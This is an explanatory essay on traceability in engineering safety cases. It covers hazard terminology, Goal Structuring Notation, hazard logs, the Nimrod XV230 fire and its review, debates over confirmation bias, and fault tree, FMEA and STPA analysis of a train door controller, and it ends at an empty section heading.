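# Traceability from hazards to causes and countermeasures in safety arguments

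## Safety cases, hazards and countermeasures

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The organisation that builds or runs the system, such as a nuclear plant, an oil platform or a driverless car, writes the safety case, and in several industries a regulator must accept it before operation can begin. Much of any safety case covers hazards, the ways the system could hurt someone, and what the designers did about each. Traceability lets a reader follow each hazard to its causes, and each cause to the countermeasure meant to stop it.

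Many safety cases don't trace hazards to their causes and countermeasures. In *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases*, Gleirscher and Carlan (2017) complained that the usual templates for such arguments record that a hazard has been mitigated but leave unclear why and how. They thought an argument should refer to the chain of causes that triggers the hazard and to the change that breaks the chain. It is hard to discuss whether that demand is reasonable, and how far anyone can meet it for systems whose workings nobody fully understands, without first defining a few terms that engineers use rather loosely.

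### Hazard, cause, accident, risk, countermeasure

If the thermostat on a house's hot-water tank sticks, the heater keeps running and the water at the bath tap becomes hot enough to scald. The scalding water at the tap is the hazard, which is a state or event of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. It exists whether or not anyone is in the bath. If a child climbs in and is hurt, that is the accident. The stuck thermostat is one possible cause of the hazard, and another is somebody turning the dial too far. The causal chain is the sequence or combination of events and conditions through which the hazard arises and leads to harm. Here it runs from the thermostat through the tank and the tap to the child's skin. Risk is a judgement about likelihood and severity together, so a house without children can have the same hazard as a house with children but a much lower risk.

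A countermeasure is a requirement, a design change or a process step that aims to remove a hazard, make it less likely or limit its effects. For the bath, the requirement might be that the tap never delivers water above a set temperature. The design change might be a valve that mixes in cold water just before the tap, and the process step might be a yearly test of the valve. These depend on one another because the requirement has no effect unless the valve enforces it, and the valve could seize unnoticed if nobody tests it.

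Gleirscher and Carlan use "hazard" for nearly everything that a hazard analysis finds, including failed components, so the stuck thermostat would also be a hazard. The narrower sense, which covers only the dangerous state, is better for tracing because it keeps separate words for that state and its causes. If one word covered both, a report of a mitigated hazard could mean either that somebody replaced the thermostat or that somebody fitted the valve.

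### What a safety case contains

Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, says a safety case should present a clear, comprehensive and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. Absolute safety is unattainable, so the writer has to argue that the system is safe relative to some notion of tolerable risk. The argument must also specify a context because almost anything is dangerous if used wrongly, which Kelly illustrates by inviting the reader to try arguing that an ordinary house brick is safe. The system may be a machine, a network of pipes or a set of operating procedures.

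In his experience, the argument is the part that writers neglect. He observed that an organisation can have a document titled "Safety Case" without having a safety case. He had reviewed safety cases that ran to hundreds of pages of analysis but hardly explained how the analysis related to the safety objectives, so the reader had to guess.

*Safety Case Development*, by Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, illustrates the roles of argument and evidence with a controller that has two parallel channels, or lanes. The argument is that two lanes are enough to meet the safety requirements if they fail independently. The evidence is a set of reliability calculations for the hardware and an analysis of failures that could affect both lanes at once. A reviewer who had only the failure analysis would learn that the lanes are independent but might never learn why that mattered. When Wilson and colleagues studied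 industrial safety cases, they invariably had to annotate and cross-reference them to find the argument. The argument was often convincing, and they did not think most safety cases unsound. Their account, like Kelly's, draws on the experience of reviewers rather than a count, but both identify the same problem.

### Who writes it, who reviews it, and why

The operator or the developer writes the safety case. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), a paper by an Australian offshore safety official, gives two reasons for this: those who create a risk should control it, and no inspector will ever know the installation as well as the people who run it. The regulator challenges the analysis, judges whether the control measures can work, and then checks on site that they do. Once the regulator accepts the safety case, the operator's description of how it will keep the plant safe becomes binding, and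 departing from it is an offence.

The same division of labour also applies outside heavy industry. In England, under the government guidance *Preparing a safety case report*, the "principal accountable person" for a residential building of at least seven storeys or 18 metres must prepare a report on the risks of spreading fire and structural failure, and send it to the Building Safety Regulator on request. Wilson and colleagues list other readers of safety cases, including customers, assessors, operators, designers of neighbouring systems and victims, and note that they often want conflicting things from the document.

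Some older safety law prescribed specific precautions. Britain's Power Press Regulations of 1965, which Wilkinson quotes, forbade anyone to use a press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. He contrasts this with a line from the Factories Act 1961, "Every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced", which sets a goal and leaves the choice of fence to the factory. With a goal like this, unlike with the press rules, somebody has to explain why the chosen precaution is good enough, and a safety case is this kind of explanation on a larger scale.

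The nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases. British plants needed a licence under an Act of 1965, and one of the standard licence conditions requires an adequate safety case. Wilkinson traces the principles that employers must control the risks they create and that regulations should set goals to Lord Robens's inquiry into workplace safety, which reported in 1972. Disasters prompted much of the later change. An explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974, after a badly executed modification, killed 28 people on the site. The Seveso disaster in Italy in 1976 led to a European directive, and from 1984 British manufacturers with major hazards on their sites had to write a safety report setting out what could go wrong and what they had done about it.

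Offshore oil and gas stayed outside this development until 1988, when fire and explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 men. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended that every owner or operator of an offshore installation submit a safety case to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator. HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020) recounts that regulations followed in 1992 and that operating without an accepted case is an offence. In Kelly's reading, the designers and operators involved in Piper Alpha and the Clapham rail disaster had failed to show that they had thought about safety systematically, although they had not ignored it or lacked standards altogether.

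An anecdote and a survey suggest that the change worked, but neither measures accidents. Wilkinson describes an operator who, while preparing a safety case for a platform from the 1970s, realised that long stretches of pressure-relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, and spent some £6 million fixing the problem. In HSE's survey for its 2020 review, the vast majority of respondents thought the regime was the most effective way to control major hazards offshore. However, the respondents were companies, safety representatives and regulators, all of whom work inside the regime. Many people also credited the prescriptive press regulations, together with active inspectors, with a dramatic fall in accidents, although Wilkinson doubted that anyone had researched the reasons in detail.

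Argued cases seem to have the clearest advantage where designs are too new or varied for rule-writers to list the right precautions in advance, as with driverless vehicles. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for these vehicles. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the rules require manufacturers to demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, had told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation.

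### Drawing the argument

Long arguments full of cross-references are hard to follow in prose, so researchers at the University of York developed the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s to present them as diagrams. One of Kelly's examples concerns the control system of an industrial press, where a hand could get caught in the machine. Part of the example, read from the top down, is as follows.

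A rectangle holds a *goal*, which in GSN means a claim, here that the control logic is free of faults. A line with a solid arrowhead leads down to a parallelogram holding the *strategy*, which describes the reasoning step, in this case an argument that every identified software hazard is absent. A line with a hollow arrowhead leads from the strategy to a box with rounded ends, which gives the *context*, the identified software hazards. The next goal down is the more specific claim that, once the press has passed its point of no return, only a component failure can make it close unintentionally. Solid arrows lead from that goal to two circles. These are *solutions*, which refer to evidence, here the results of a fault tree and of tests directed at the hazard.

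An *assumption* is an oval with a letter A beside it, containing a statement that the writer deliberately leaves unproved. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which defines the notation, gives the example of assuming that the analysts have identified all credible hazards. Kelly's fragment has no such oval, but it plainly depends on that assumption. If somebody later finds a software hazard missing from the list, the goal at the top loses its support even though both circles at the bottom are as sound as before.

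Solid arrows between goals represent an assertion that the lower claims, if true, suffice to establish the upper one. The working group warns that using GSN does not make an argument true, but the diagram gives reviewers a specific place to object. Claims-Arguments-Evidence, another widely used notation, builds a similar tree from claims, the arguments for them and the supporting evidence. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* treats claim trees of this kind as a simplified relative of GSN.

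The evidence in the circles often comes from hazard analysis, the work of finding out what could cause a hazard and what could follow from a failure. Gleirscher and Carlan build on three techniques:

- Fault tree analysis starts from an undesired event and works down to the combinations of causes that could produce it.
- Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the ways in which individual parts can fail and works up to the effects on the system.
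- System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) models the system as a set of control loops and looks for control actions that would be unsafe, and for their causes.

### The hazard log

A large project may have hundreds of hazards at different stages of treatment, which engineers track in a hazard log. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022) describes a log that staff update throughout a system's life. It covers the system's hazards, the accidents they could lead to and the sequences of events in between, including those that are conceivable but have never happened. The suggested entry for a hazard has a unique reference, a description, the severity of the related accident, and whether the risk needs further reduction. It also briefly describes the action taken, or justifies taking none, and cross-references the full analysis. Each control measure has an owner, such as the main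 contractor for a design change or the training authority for a lesson in a maintenance course. One administrator edits the log, and everyone else has read-only access. Safety auditors, assessors and regulators have the right to inspect it.

Every entry also has a status. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Hazard Log*, a companion page on the method, gives three examples: newly opened, awaiting confirmation of mitigation actions, and "ALARP". ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable" and means roughly that reducing the risk further would cost more than the risk warrants. Best practice is to keep a hazard open until somebody confirms that all the mitigation actions are satisfactorily complete. That can take a long time, for instance when the mitigation is an operating procedure that will be written years after the first design sketches. The administrator never deletes an entry, so a hazard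 that turns out to be out of scope or not credible is closed but stays in the log with the justification beside it.

Administratively, "mitigated" or "closed" usually means that the agreed actions are finished and that someone with the authority to do so has signed them off. Some definitions are stricter. Chambers' *Hazard Log*, an entry in a consultancy's glossary, counts a hazard as closed only after verification that the measures are in place and effective. Its own specimen entry, on foam breaking off the Space Shuttle's propellant tank at launch, shows how hard that standard is to meet. The recorded risk reduction measure is that the mission plan, which was to gain a procedure for inspecting the heat shield, passed its review. The entry gives the residual risk as "None" and the status as "closed", but lists research into how to stop the foam from detaching under other proposed actions.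 The entry is only an illustration, but inspecting the heat shield finds damage after the foam has struck and does not prevent the foam from detaching.

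## What a claim of mitigation must contain

The simplest argument that engineers have dealt with a hazard is "hazard 1 mitigated, see evidence about hazard 1". In GSN, it is one rectangle with one circle underneath. This is an asserted mitigation, which states that somebody has mitigated a hazard but doesn't explain how. Gleirscher and Carlan drew on a 1999 thesis by David Pumfrey to criticize such arguments.

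Kelly had listed much the same habit among seven traps for people who write safety cases. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) repeats the list. It is a speech to nuclear engineers by the judge who investigated the loss of a British military aircraft. In this trap, a diagram claims "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refers the reader to the hazard log, when the real argument is not so straightforward.

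Such a claim may well be true, but the same words could describe a countermeasure that addresses the wrong cause or that nobody has installed yet. A reviewer would have to redo the engineers' reasoning to find out whether the claim is true.

### Five claims in place of one

For the bath with the sticking thermostat, the bare argument would be "scalding water mitigated, see valve test report". Anyone who accepts it is accepting at least five separate claims:

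1. The hazard arises through this cause. (The thermostat sticks and the heater keeps running.)
2. The countermeasure acts on this link of the causal chain. (The valve adds cold water between the tank and the tap.)
3. The countermeasure is in place and works when the cause occurs. (Somebody fitted the valve, and it keeps the tap below the limit even when the tank is far too hot.)
4. The remaining paths to the hazard are acceptable. (The valve could seize, or the cold supply could fail.)
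5. The countermeasure adds no unacceptable new hazard. (Lukewarm water standing in the pipe after the valve could breed bacteria.)

To demonstrate a mitigation, a safety argument must include the cause, the point of intervention (the link of the chain on which the countermeasure acts), and evidence that the countermeasure works there. This covers the first three claims, but the bath can still be dangerous, because blocking one path to a hazard does not block the others. Whether the hazard as a whole is under control also depends on the last two claims.

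If a safety argument doesn't state the cause of a hazard, the countermeasure may not address any specific failure. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, give the example of infusion pumps, which feed drugs or fluids into a patient at a set rate. A fault called key bounce makes the software register one keystroke as several, so a nurse who enters 10 millilitres an hour may get 100. A requirement that the software handle keystrokes correctly would give a tester no reason to look for key bounce. Hawkins and colleagues therefore ask for safety requirements that address specific failure modes in a concrete and verifiable way. The US Food and Drug Administration reported 87 recalls of infusion pumps over safety concerns between 2005 and 2009, though software was only one source of the problems.

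A countermeasure can also be well tested but not act on the causal path to the harm. A mixing valve on the kitchen tap might pass its tests and do nothing to protect a child in the bath from scalding. Or a countermeasure might act later in the causal chain than readers assume, like the inspection of the Space Shuttle's heat shield after foam had struck it. If the argument doesn't identify the link that the countermeasure acts on, a reviewer can't detect either problem from the test report, even when the report is accurate.

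A claim of mitigation must also show that the countermeasure exists and works when it is needed. Ordinary operation provides little evidence of this, since a mixing valve, for example, does almost nothing while the thermostat is working. NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, probably shut down its descent engines too early because of a software error. Hawkins and colleagues report that testing had been inadequate, especially for the brief false signals from the touchdown sensors that the software had to cope with.

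Once a countermeasure has been shown to work, it is easy to forget the other paths to the hazard. On 1 August 2005, the crew of a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur received a burst of serious alerts and false indications, and the autopilot behaved dangerously. One of the aircraft's accelerometers had failed some four years earlier and had given readings that were far too high. The software had ignored it, as specified, and used a back-up. But after a shutdown and restart, the software no longer treated the broken accelerometer as faulty, so when the back-up failed too, the software went back to the broken one. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and returned safely to Perth. "The accelerometer fails, and the software switches to another" is a reasonable claim of demonstrated mitigation for a single failure, but it does not cover a restart followed by a second failure.

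A countermeasure can introduce new hazards. An aircraft's spoilers and thrust reversers help it slow down on the runway, but deploying them in flight could be catastrophic. The software of the Airbus A320-200 therefore kept the spoilers locked unless both main landing gears each carried more than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The thrust reversers depended on the weight condition alone. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, banked to the right for a crosswind that turned out to be a tailwind. Only one landing gear carried weight, and its wheel slid on the water instead of spinning up. Neither condition was met, the pilots had no override, and two of the 70 people on board died when the aircraft hit an embankment.

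Hawkins and colleagues use the Warsaw accident to show how detailed requirements can lose the intent of the requirement they came from, since the software met its specification exactly. The accident equally shows how a countermeasure can create a new hazard. The lock kept the spoilers from opening in the air but, under an unusual combination of weather and piloting, also took away the means of stopping on the ground.

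The first three claims concern a cause, a place and a test result, which an engineer can point to. The last two are that nothing unacceptable remains, and no list of remaining paths comes with proof that it is complete. A writer can support these two only by describing how the analysts searched for such paths, and a reviewer should expect them to be the weakest part of an honest argument.

### The Nimrod fire

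A well-documented failure of a safety case concerns a single hazard, H73. RAF Nimrod XV230, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Helmand province in Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. The British government commissioned Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the wider causes and published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, on 28 October 2009.

Fuel escaped, most likely through an overflow during air-to-air refuelling, and collected in the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, an enclosed space low in the fuselage. The Cross-Feed/SCP duct, which carried hot air through the same bay, ignited the fuel. Haddon-Cave had no doubt about the duct's role, and in a later speech he put the temperature of such pipes at 400 degrees. The crew could not reach the fire, and the bay had no automatic fire suppression. The source of the fuel is only probable, because most of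 the wreckage disappeared before anyone could examine it, and Haddon-Cave rejected the coroner's view of that source.

Three design changes had brought fuel and heat together. The Review's executive summary, which Parallel Project Training reprints as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, places the original cross-feed duct in about 1969, an addition to the duct in about 1979 and the permanent refuelling modification in about 1989. Each change had its own purpose, but each needed to be checked against the question behind the fifth claim, which is whether a change that is sensible in itself creates a hazard in combination with what is already there.

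The Nimrod safety case was the best chance to ask that question. It was prepared between April 2001 and March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the Nimrod Review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

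BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups overlap, since H73, the fire hazard from the duct, was in both. For many of these hazards, the only entry was a vague recommendation for further work. According to the executive summary, the company gave its customer the misleading impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the task, and deliberately withheld how much was still open. The project team then settled the outstanding risks itself, on what Haddon-Cave called a manifestly inadequate basis, and categorised H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of its reports.

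H73's final category therefore had even less support than an asserted mitigation usually has. "Tolerable" is a judgement about the size of a risk, and somebody can enter it in a log without claiming to have done anything about the hazard. To fill in the five claims, somebody would have had to write down that fuel could collect next to a very hot duct, and then look for the countermeasure that stopped it from collecting, kept it away from the duct or put out the fire. Haddon-Cave complained in particular that the safety case never addressed the missing fire suppression, despite the obvious danger of having fuel so close to high temperatures.

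According to Haddon-Cave, nobody looked harder because the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, since it had flown successfully for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the permanent refuelling modification was only about 15 years old and the RAF had been using the fleet more heavily since the late 1990s. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s were also warnings, as was the rupture of part of the same duct system on another Nimrod, XV227, in November 2004, while the safety case was still in preparation.

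He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that, with proper skill, care and attention, it would have identified the fire risks and the loss of XV230 would have been avoidable. This is a strong counterfactual claim, but the causal chain was simple enough to make it believable.

The form of the argument was only partly to blame. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, the Review's chapter on the organisation behind the project team, describes years of reorganisation and a target of cutting the logistics organisation's output costs by 20%. The head of the project team said that at times he had felt "abandoned" after his superiors' level of supervision disappeared. Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained the personal failures but did not excuse them. A better template would not have given the team more time or made its adviser read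 the reports.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", bring the work in-house and give the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major part in it. Personnel at the Nimrods' home base had taken no part in the original safety case, and very few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave later said in a speech to the oil and gas industry that the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations. British guidance still uses the Nimrod case. *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, draws on it in a chapter on pitfalls, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation devotes an appendix of its guide for inspectors to the Nimrod shortcomings.

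### Confirmation bias

Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases in general, not only the Nimrod's, argued that an aircraft was safe instead of examining why hazards might make it unsafe, and so tended to be self-fulfilling. Nancy Leveson, the engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who developed STPA, extended this into an objection to safety cases as a method. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, defines a safety case as an argument for why the system is safe. Someone asked to make that argument will tend to look for evidence of safety and overlook evidence of danger. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

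*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), which sets out a method for building such arguments, notes that Leveson's criticisms closely match Haddon-Cave's. Andrew Rae, a safety researcher, summarised Leveson on a mailing list for safety engineers as arguing that a safety case can draw the regulator into the presenter's way of thinking when the regulator ought to act as an adversary. Chris Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research indicating that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce.

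Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld, defended safety cases against Rae's criticism in a thread titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014). He asked why, if the bias is such a problem, it doesn't also affect the engineers who assess civil aircraft, which are approved without a safety case regime. He later added that he knew companies that presented the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and that he saw no systematic bias among the assessors. This is a fair point against the idea that safety cases are uniquely bad, but it is one observer's impression, and he would have seen no difference between the systems if assessors were equally biased under both.

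Tracy White, who had written a number of safety cases, accepted in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014) that a safety case author starts out intending to argue that the system is safe. White asked why anyone would begin without that expectation, but said an author can claim only what the evidence supports. That is true of a careful author, but Leveson's objection is mostly about evidence that nobody looks for. A claim can fit all the collected evidence even if nobody has run the test that would undermine it.

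The reply most relevant to mitigation comes from Gleirscher and Carlan. Before anyone argues for safety, analysts use fault trees, FMEA or STPA to show that there are hazards. Starting the argument from those results should reduce the bias. The Nimrod case shows the limit of this. Analysts had already identified the hazard and numbered it H73, but people's belief that the aircraft was safe anyway distorted their later judgement of how much it mattered.

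A related remedy is to change what the safety case sets out to prove. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid advised Haddon-Cave that a safety case should argue that the risks are under control and point out where controls are inadequate and need further work. The five claims serve the same purpose because each can fail in a way that a sceptical reader can look for. Anyone who has flown in an aircraft may be inclined to say it is safe, but they cannot give a reassuring answer to "What stops leaked fuel from reaching the duct?" unless something does. An author can still choose a convenient cause and an easy test, so the questions work best when someone else asks them.

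In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins support safety cases but take criticism of them seriously. They reject some objections as based on false premises, such as the belief that engineers only ever write a safety case at the end of development. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They also admit that very little serious research has examined whether safety cases improve safety, and describe published success stories as little more than detailed anecdotes. They add that the same is true of most safety activities, because the effects are so hard to measure.

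The critics have no better data. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, called this a bold statement that had drawn particular attention to her paper. Comparing industries cannot settle the matter, because offshore drilling was dangerous long before it had safety cases. Nobody has measured how much safer systems become when authors spell out the five claims, so for now the case against bare assertion rests on the logic of those claims and on accidents like the Nimrod's.

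### When a short assertion is enough

Spelling out five claims for every hazard could easily produce the kind of safety case that Haddon-Cave attacked, one that is impenetrably long and gives trivial hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones. Lord Cullen, who investigated the Ladbroke Grove rail crash after his inquiry into Piper Alpha, thought it was enough for a safety case to point to the operator's methods for controlling individual risks and to where the details could be found.

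A single line in the safety case can meet the demand for demonstrated mitigation if it is backed by a full hazard log entry of the kind the UK Ministry of Defence asks for. A reader who followed the reference for H73 would have found an open hazard and, later, an unjustified category.

Hawkins and colleagues hold that confidence in the evidence should be proportional to the software's contribution to the risk. On the Boeing 777, a failure of the primary flight computer could leave the pilots with no control and no backup, so its developers used triple redundancy and mathematical proofs. The Sizewell B nuclear power station has a computerised protection system backed up by a separate hard-wired one. Because their failures are sufficiently independent, the computerised system needs less evidence than it would if it stood alone.

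Deciding that a hazard deserves only a line requires some knowledge of its causal chain, as does the judgement that H73 is tolerable. A sensible order is to trace the cause first, at least roughly, and then limit how much of the tracing goes into the main document.

Hawkins and colleagues concede that, for ordinary programming errors, it may be unrealistic to establish how each possible error could lead to a hazard, and that developers may have to rely on accepted good practice instead. They still want developers to justify that practice from experience of how that type of error has caused safety incidents. Even small errors can contribute to such incidents. During the first Gulf War, a loss of precision in a number conversion was one reason a Patriot battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 soldiers.

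A short assertion is most likely to suffice when the designers have removed the hazard outright. If the homeowner replaces the hot-water tank with a heater that physically cannot heat water to a scalding temperature, a stuck thermostat or a dial turned too far can no longer lead to scalding water at the tap. The argument therefore need not name a cause or a link. It has to show only that the new heater has this limit and that nothing else supplies the tap.

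People sometimes confuse removing a hazard with removing one of its causes. Taking the hot duct out of the Nimrod's dry bay would have removed the ignition source that destroyed XV230, but fuel could still have pooled there, and the safety argument would still have had to address other possible ignition sources. Even when a hazard is removed, the change can create new ones. If the replacement heater stores its water lukewarm, it won't scald anyone, but *Legionella* bacteria thrive at such temperatures.

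## How hazard analysis traces a causal chain

Engineers have to work out the causal chain leading to a hazard before they can name its cause and the link that a countermeasure acts on. They can trace the chain with fault tree analysis, FMEA or STPA, but different methods can lead them to quite different causes for the same dangerous event.

Gleirscher and Carlan use the example of a controller that operates one door of a train. It opens the door at the request of a passenger or the conductor and closes it at the request of the conductor, but only when it is appropriate to do so. The system has four safety requirements:

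- SR1: lock the doors closed while the train is moving.
- SR2: prevent the train from moving while the doors are not locked.
- SR3: do not harm anyone in the doorway.
- SR4: allow people to open the doors by hand in an emergency, once the train has stopped.

The parts of such a system form a loop. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) describes this loop for a similar train door. A sensor sends the door's position to the controller, which also receives signals about the train's position and emergencies. The controller sends an open or close command to an actuator, which moves the door, and the sensor sends back the new position.

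From SR1 and SR2, Gleirscher and Carlan derive the event "train departs with open doors". This is a hazard because somebody could fall out.

### Fault trees: from the event back to its causes

Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in 1961 to find the combinations of failures that could launch a Minuteman missile by accident. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) reproduces a tree from the original study that shows how a hot-water tank could burst. The tank bursts if its relief valve fails to open and at least one part of the temperature control (the temperature device, the controller or the gas valve) also fails.

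The analyst puts the undesired event at the top of the fault tree and connects it to its causes through gates. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events directly below it occur, while the event above an OR gate occurs if any one of them does. A cut set is a set of basic failures that together produce the top event, and it is minimal if no smaller set within it would do so. Failures of the relief valve, the controller and the gas valve form a cut set for the burst tank, but it isn't minimal, because failures of the relief valve and the gas valve alone would burst the tank.

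*Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) explains a standard procedure for finding the minimal cut sets. The analyst starts a table with the top event as its only entry and then replaces each gate with its inputs. The inputs of an AND gate go into the same row, while each input of an OR gate gets its own row. Once only basic failures remain, the analyst deletes any row that contains every failure in another row. For the tank, this leaves three rows, each pairing the relief valve with one part of the temperature control. The relief valve deserves particular attention because it is in all three.

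Gleirscher and Carlan give an example of a minimal cut set for the train that departs with open doors, in which the optical encoder is broken or faulty and the additional infrared sensors are faulty too. An optical encoder is a sensor that tracks the movement of a mechanism, here the door's. If it wrongly indicates a closed door, the infrared sensors can still reveal the error, so both have to fail, and anything that keeps either of them working blocks this path.

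The two faults are not strictly sufficient, because somebody must also start the train while a door is open. *Causality and Temporal Dependencies in the Design of Fault Management Systems* (2017) uses a weaker definition of a cut set, in which the faults may but need not lead to the top event. An analyst who wants a sufficient combination can add the open door and the start command to the tree as conditions.

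### The probability of the top event

The gates correspond to two rules of probability:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If A and B are independent, the first rule simplifies to P(A) × P(B). The second rule subtracts the probability that both events occur because the addition counts it twice.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that at any departure the encoder is faulty with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and so are the infrared sensors. If these faults are independent, the probability of both is 1 in a million. Suppose also that a hardware fault in the controller, with a probability of 1 in 100,000, is enough by itself to make an open door register as closed. That fault is a minimal cut set with a single member. Adding the two cut sets gives

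P(train departs with open doors) ≈ 0.000001 + 0.00001 = 0.000011

or 11 in a million, assuming that somebody tries to start the train with a door open. The sum ignores the chance that both cut sets occur at once, which is only about 1 in 100 billion.

The analyst generally multiplies the probabilities within each minimal cut set and adds up the results. This sum, called the rare-event approximation, is an upper bound on the probability of the top event, and a close one if the cut sets are all improbable. In Jahanian's worked example, a protective system with seven minimal cut sets has a probability of about 45 in a million of being unavailable. The simultaneous failure of its two valves accounts for about 95% of that probability, so better sensors would barely reduce it.

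The multiplication is valid only if the failures within a cut set are independent. If ice can block both kinds of door sensor, the infrared sensors are more likely to be faulty when the encoder is. Raising that conditional probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 makes the sensor cut set a hundred times as probable. Thomas gives the Space Shuttle Challenger as an example. Engineers originally believed that its primary and backup O-ring seals were redundant, but cold affected both. Gleirscher and Carlan leave such common causes out of their example for simplicity.

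Jahanian also requires the tree to be coherent, meaning that an additional failure never makes the system safer. His counterexample is a leaking gas pipe. A valve that closes as designed cuts off the leak, but pressure then builds behind it, and if a relief valve sticks, the pipe can rupture and the gas explode. One path to the explosion therefore includes a valve that worked, and the usual bounds on the probability may no longer hold.

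### FMEA: from a failure to its effects

In an FMEA, analysts list the ways each component could fail and work out the causes and effects of each failure mode. They rate how severe the worst effect would be, how often the failure is likely to occur and how likely someone is to detect it, then combine the ratings into a risk priority number.

One failure mode Gleirscher and Carlan examine is "door controller calculates wrong door position". If the controller registers an open door as closed, the train can depart with the door open. If it registers a closed door as open, the train stays at the platform and passengers are late. FMEA covers both errors, and Thomas objects that analysts spend as much effort on the harmless failures as on the dangerous ones.

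The wrong position is an intermediate step in the causal chain, which the fault tree traces from the other end. Faulty sensors or assembly mistakes can cause it, and one of the measures in Gleirscher and Carlan's example is a check for correct wiring and sensor application. Working through the controller's failure modes can therefore reveal a causal path that an analyst considering only broken sensors would miss.

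FMEA normally considers one failure at a time, which is a serious limitation for this door. The row for the encoder would list the infrared sensors as compensating for its failure, and vice versa. Both rows would be correct, but neither would show that the train can leave with its doors open if the encoder and the infrared sensors both fail.

### STPA: from the accident to an unsafe command

Thomas had already applied STPA to a train door similar to Gleirscher and Carlan's, though they did not use STPA themselves. He begins with the accidents to prevent: a person falls out of the train, a closing door hits someone, or people are trapped inside during an emergency. Next, he identifies the hazards that could lead to these accidents, such as doors that are open when the train is away from a platform. He then draws the control loop and examines each command in it.

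A command can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to give it when it is needed, give it when it is dangerous, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it for too long. In the door example, the controller might not command the doors closed before the train moves. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) requires analysts to name the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the resulting hazard for every such unsafe control action.

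Context matters because a command to open the train doors is routine at a platform but dangerous at speed. Thomas lists the combinations of the train's motion, its position and whether there is an emergency, and asks for each whether giving or withholding the command would be hazardous. If both would be, the design has a conflict that engineers must resolve. A fire on a moving train could create such a conflict, because people might fall out if the doors open and might be trapped with the fire if they stay closed. In his table, Thomas classifies opening the doors as hazardous in this case, assuming that passengers can escape to the next car.

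The last step is to find out why an unsafe control action might occur. The controller acts on a process model, its stored information about the state of the train and the doors. That information may be wrong because an encoder is broken, as in the fault tree, because a signal is delayed, or because the designers never provided the signal. A working sensor can also mislead. Leveson and Thomas mention wheels that lock while an aircraft is still moving, so that a wheel sensor correctly measures a speed of zero. The analyst also considers correct commands that the equipment doesn't carry out, perhaps because an actuator is stuck.

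Some of the resulting scenarios involve no failure. *Safety Analysis and Design Improvement for Semi-Automatic Train Operation* (Suzuki, 2025) applies STPA to plans for partly automating the Tokaido Shinkansen, a high-speed line in Japan. In one scenario, every component works as specified, but a train departs while a passenger is standing undetected between the train doors and the platform doors.

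### Two trains that left with their doors open

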